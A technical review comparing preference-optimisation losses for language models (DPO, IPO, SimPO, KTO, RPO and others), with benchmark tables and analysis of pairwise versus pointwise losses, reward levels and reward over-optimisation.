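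The table below gives the best results for each loss. The Llama columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult, mostly technical requests. The last column shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for models trained on mathematical pairs.

| Loss | Type | Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics |
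|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Log-ratio | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Log-ratio | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Average log-likelihood | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Log-odds | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Log-ratio | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | Log-ratio | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
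| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Log-ratio | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Log-odds | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

The choice between log-ratio and log-odds makes no consistent difference. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, log-odds gave the best pairwise result and the worst pointwise one. SimPO's lead over DPO shrank to less than a point, and DPO was ahead on mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter runs used only one learning rate for SimPO, so more tuning might have helped it a little.

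At this size, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise loss on both benchmarks, and the average gap on AlpacaEval 2 is 5.1 points. Of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, the actual split gives the largest gap, so p = 0.014, the lowest value the test can produce. Mistral 7B shows the same separation. The 3-billion-parameter model has a gap of only half a point, and the smaller Qwen model shows no clear separation on mathematics.

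The test treats the eight losses as independent, although several are closely related. Gorbatovski and colleagues provide better evidence with experiments that use the same score in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. With the score from *AlphaPO*, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 31.6% on mathematics using the pairwise loss and 29.2% using the pointwise one. With the score from f-DPO, it reached 28.4% and 27.5%, respectively.

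The f-DPO score also shows that rewards that rank responses identically can produce different models. The score is −β π_ref(y|x)/π_θ(y|x), or −βe^(−ρ), where ρ is the log-ratio. It increases with ρ, so on any given model it ranks responses exactly as DPO's reward does. Yet the model trained with the pairwise version scored 4.4 points below DPO's. The function that maps the log-ratio to a score affects which pairs get the most weight in training, even though it doesn't change the ranking.

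The reference model made training more robust but didn't raise the best score that a well-tuned loss could reach. Losses with a log-ratio worked over a wider range of learning rates and β values, and DPO and IPO generally did best when the first stage used only 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO. The result for APO-Zero, the method in the table most similar to KTO, suggests that KTO would be in the lower group, but KTO's moving reference point could change that.

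### Prompt-specific bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt-specific bias, the average score a model gives to the responses to one prompt. The gradient of a pairwise loss pushes the two scores in a pair in opposite directions by equal amounts, while the gradient of a pointwise loss also depends on how high or low the scores are.

For example, suppose a prompt has two good responses, and the preferred one scores 3 while the other scores 1. The logistic pairwise loss raises the first score and lowers the second, each with a weight of 0.12. The corresponding pointwise loss, which ASFT uses, raises the first with a weight of 0.05 and lowers the second with a weight of 0.73. Most of the pointwise update lowers the prompt's average score, although the responses are already in the right order.

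According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, this takes up capacity that the model could have used for harder pairs. On an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it learns too little for the difference to matter. The gap should therefore appear at intermediate difficulty.

A toy experiment compared pairwise and pointwise losses by training a tiny neural network to score artificial responses to artificial prompts. When the quality of both responses was raised by the same amount on half of the prompts, the two types of loss did about equally well with one hidden unit. Pairwise losses did better with three units, and the two types converged with more than four. Without the increase in quality, all the losses were equally accurate. DPO, SimPO and ORPO are the same loss in this setting, so the experiment tests the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses but not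 the choice of reward.

The formula for Cal-DPO supports their account. Its two squared terms can be rewritten as

½(ρ_w − ρ_l − 1/β)² + ½(ρ_w + ρ_l)²

Cal-DPO combines a DPO loss, an IPO loss with a different target, and a penalty on the level of the reward, (ρ_w + ρ_l)². The penalty is the only term that is not pairwise, and it only pulls the pair's average log-ratio towards zero. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Cal-DPO scored 3.6 points below DPO and 5.0 below IPO.

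The weak point is difficulty, because Gorbatovski and colleagues classify their tasks as easy, intermediate or hard after seeing the results, and almost any pattern of gaps would fit some classification. Measuring difficulty beforehand, for example by the accuracy of a fixed reward model on the same pairs, would make the prediction testable.

### Training for a known judge

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA included KTO in their comparison. They used a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, both to label the training pairs and to judge the finished models. This avoids the common problem that the preferences in the training data may differ from those of the benchmark's judge. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several answers from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, then used the one with the highest reward as the preferred response and a random one as the rejected response.

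The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned model before preference training, on new prompts from the same source. Besides the standard losses, it includes two versions of Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), one with a logistic loss and one with a squared loss. RPO trains the log-ratio gap to match the judge's actual reward gap.

| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 |
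| SimPO | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO, logistic | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO, squared | 63.3 | 72.1 |

DPO and SimPO have different rewards but score within about two points of each other at both sizes. The two versions of RPO have the same reward and the same targets, yet they differ by about six points. Here too, the shape of the loss matters more than the formula for the reward. But IPO, which has a squared loss, did well in the retuned comparison, so squared losses are not always worse. Sun and colleagues ran each 70-billion-parameter model only once.

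Logistic RPO was trained on data that included how much better the preferred response was, while DPO's data only recorded which response won. The extra information should help the implicit reward match the judge, but it didn't produce a better model. Sun and colleagues did not report how accurate either implicit reward was, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about whether accuracy improves the model.

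KTO scored about 5 points lower than DPO and SimPO on the smaller model and more than 10 points lower on the larger one. This is consistent with the weakness of pointwise losses on chat data. The way the team built its pairs may also have lowered KTO's score, because KTO treats random answers as undesirable even though they are often good.

### The reward of preferred answers

On reasoning tasks, KTO has done better. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, trained the Eurus models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems, together with UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives average scores on twelve tests, mostly of reasoning:

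| Training | Eurus 7B | Eurus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.5 | 57.1 |
| KTO | 48.8 | 58.4 |
| NCA | 48.1 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 44.5 | Training failed |

The gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers kept widening on the 7-billion-parameter model under all three losses (DPO, KTO and NCA). The reward of preferred answers rose and stayed positive under KTO and NCA but fell below zero under DPO. At the end of training, this reward was highest for KTO, then NCA, then DPO, the same order as the models' scores. DPO training of the larger model failed because its rewards fell without limit.

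Yuan and colleagues suggest that the level matters more for reasoning than for chat, because a problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones. If a model assigns less probability to a correct proof, it will probably assign more to something wrong, whereas a chat model that makes one good answer less likely may well write another good one.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Three losses would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and at 70 billion parameters NCA beat KTO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen models on a mathematics subset of the same collection of solutions. There, DPO raised average accuracy from 22.2% to 30.2% at 7 billion parameters and from 24.0% to 32.8% at 14 billion, beating NCA at both sizes. DPO's failure in the Eurus experiments may therefore have come from its settings or from the rest of the training data.

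Even if the pattern holds, it concerns the policy more than the reward's ranking accuracy, because the level of the reward does not affect that accuracy.

A falling reward isn't always a bad sign either. Rafailov and colleagues point out that engineers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, and for such samples

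average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can't rise above zero, and it falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their summarisation runs, as the average reward of held-out preferred summaries fell, the win rate first improved and then declined. The positive averages under KTO and NCA don't contradict this limit, but imply that the preferred solutions differed from the reference model's typical output, or that the policy had learned those particular solutions.

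### Over-optimisation

The same rise and fall appears when Rafailov and colleagues plot the win rate against the distance between the policy and the reference model. They fitted it with the formula

win rate = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. The curve rises until d = e^(a/b − 1), then falls. The formula comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who studied ordinary reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one fixed reward model in place of human raters, trained a second on its labels, and measured how the first model's score changed as they optimised a policy against the second. Because the second model is an imperfect copy of the first, too much optimisation against it can lower the first model's score.

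Direct alignment shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. With a small β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model, many of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost immediately. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curves but did not prevent the decline, so longer summaries were not the only cause.

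IPO was the least affected. With the same settings, it generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and SLiC-HF did, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Since all three share a scoring rule here, the advantage must come from IPO's finite target, which limits how far training goes.

Reward accuracy has a much larger effect when a policy generates new answers and trains on their scores. Sun and colleagues tested this with the logistic version of RPO. When the judge itself scored the new answers, the win rate reached 78.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 85.7% for the 70-billion-parameter one. With an ordinary reward model trained on the preference data, the win rates were 57.3% and 52.9%, and the learned reward kept rising during training while the judge's scores fell. DPO, trained directly on the preference pairs, did much better than RPO with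 the learned reward, at 70.5% and 81.7%. Its training answers were fixed in advance, so it could not train on new answers that an inaccurate reward had overrated.
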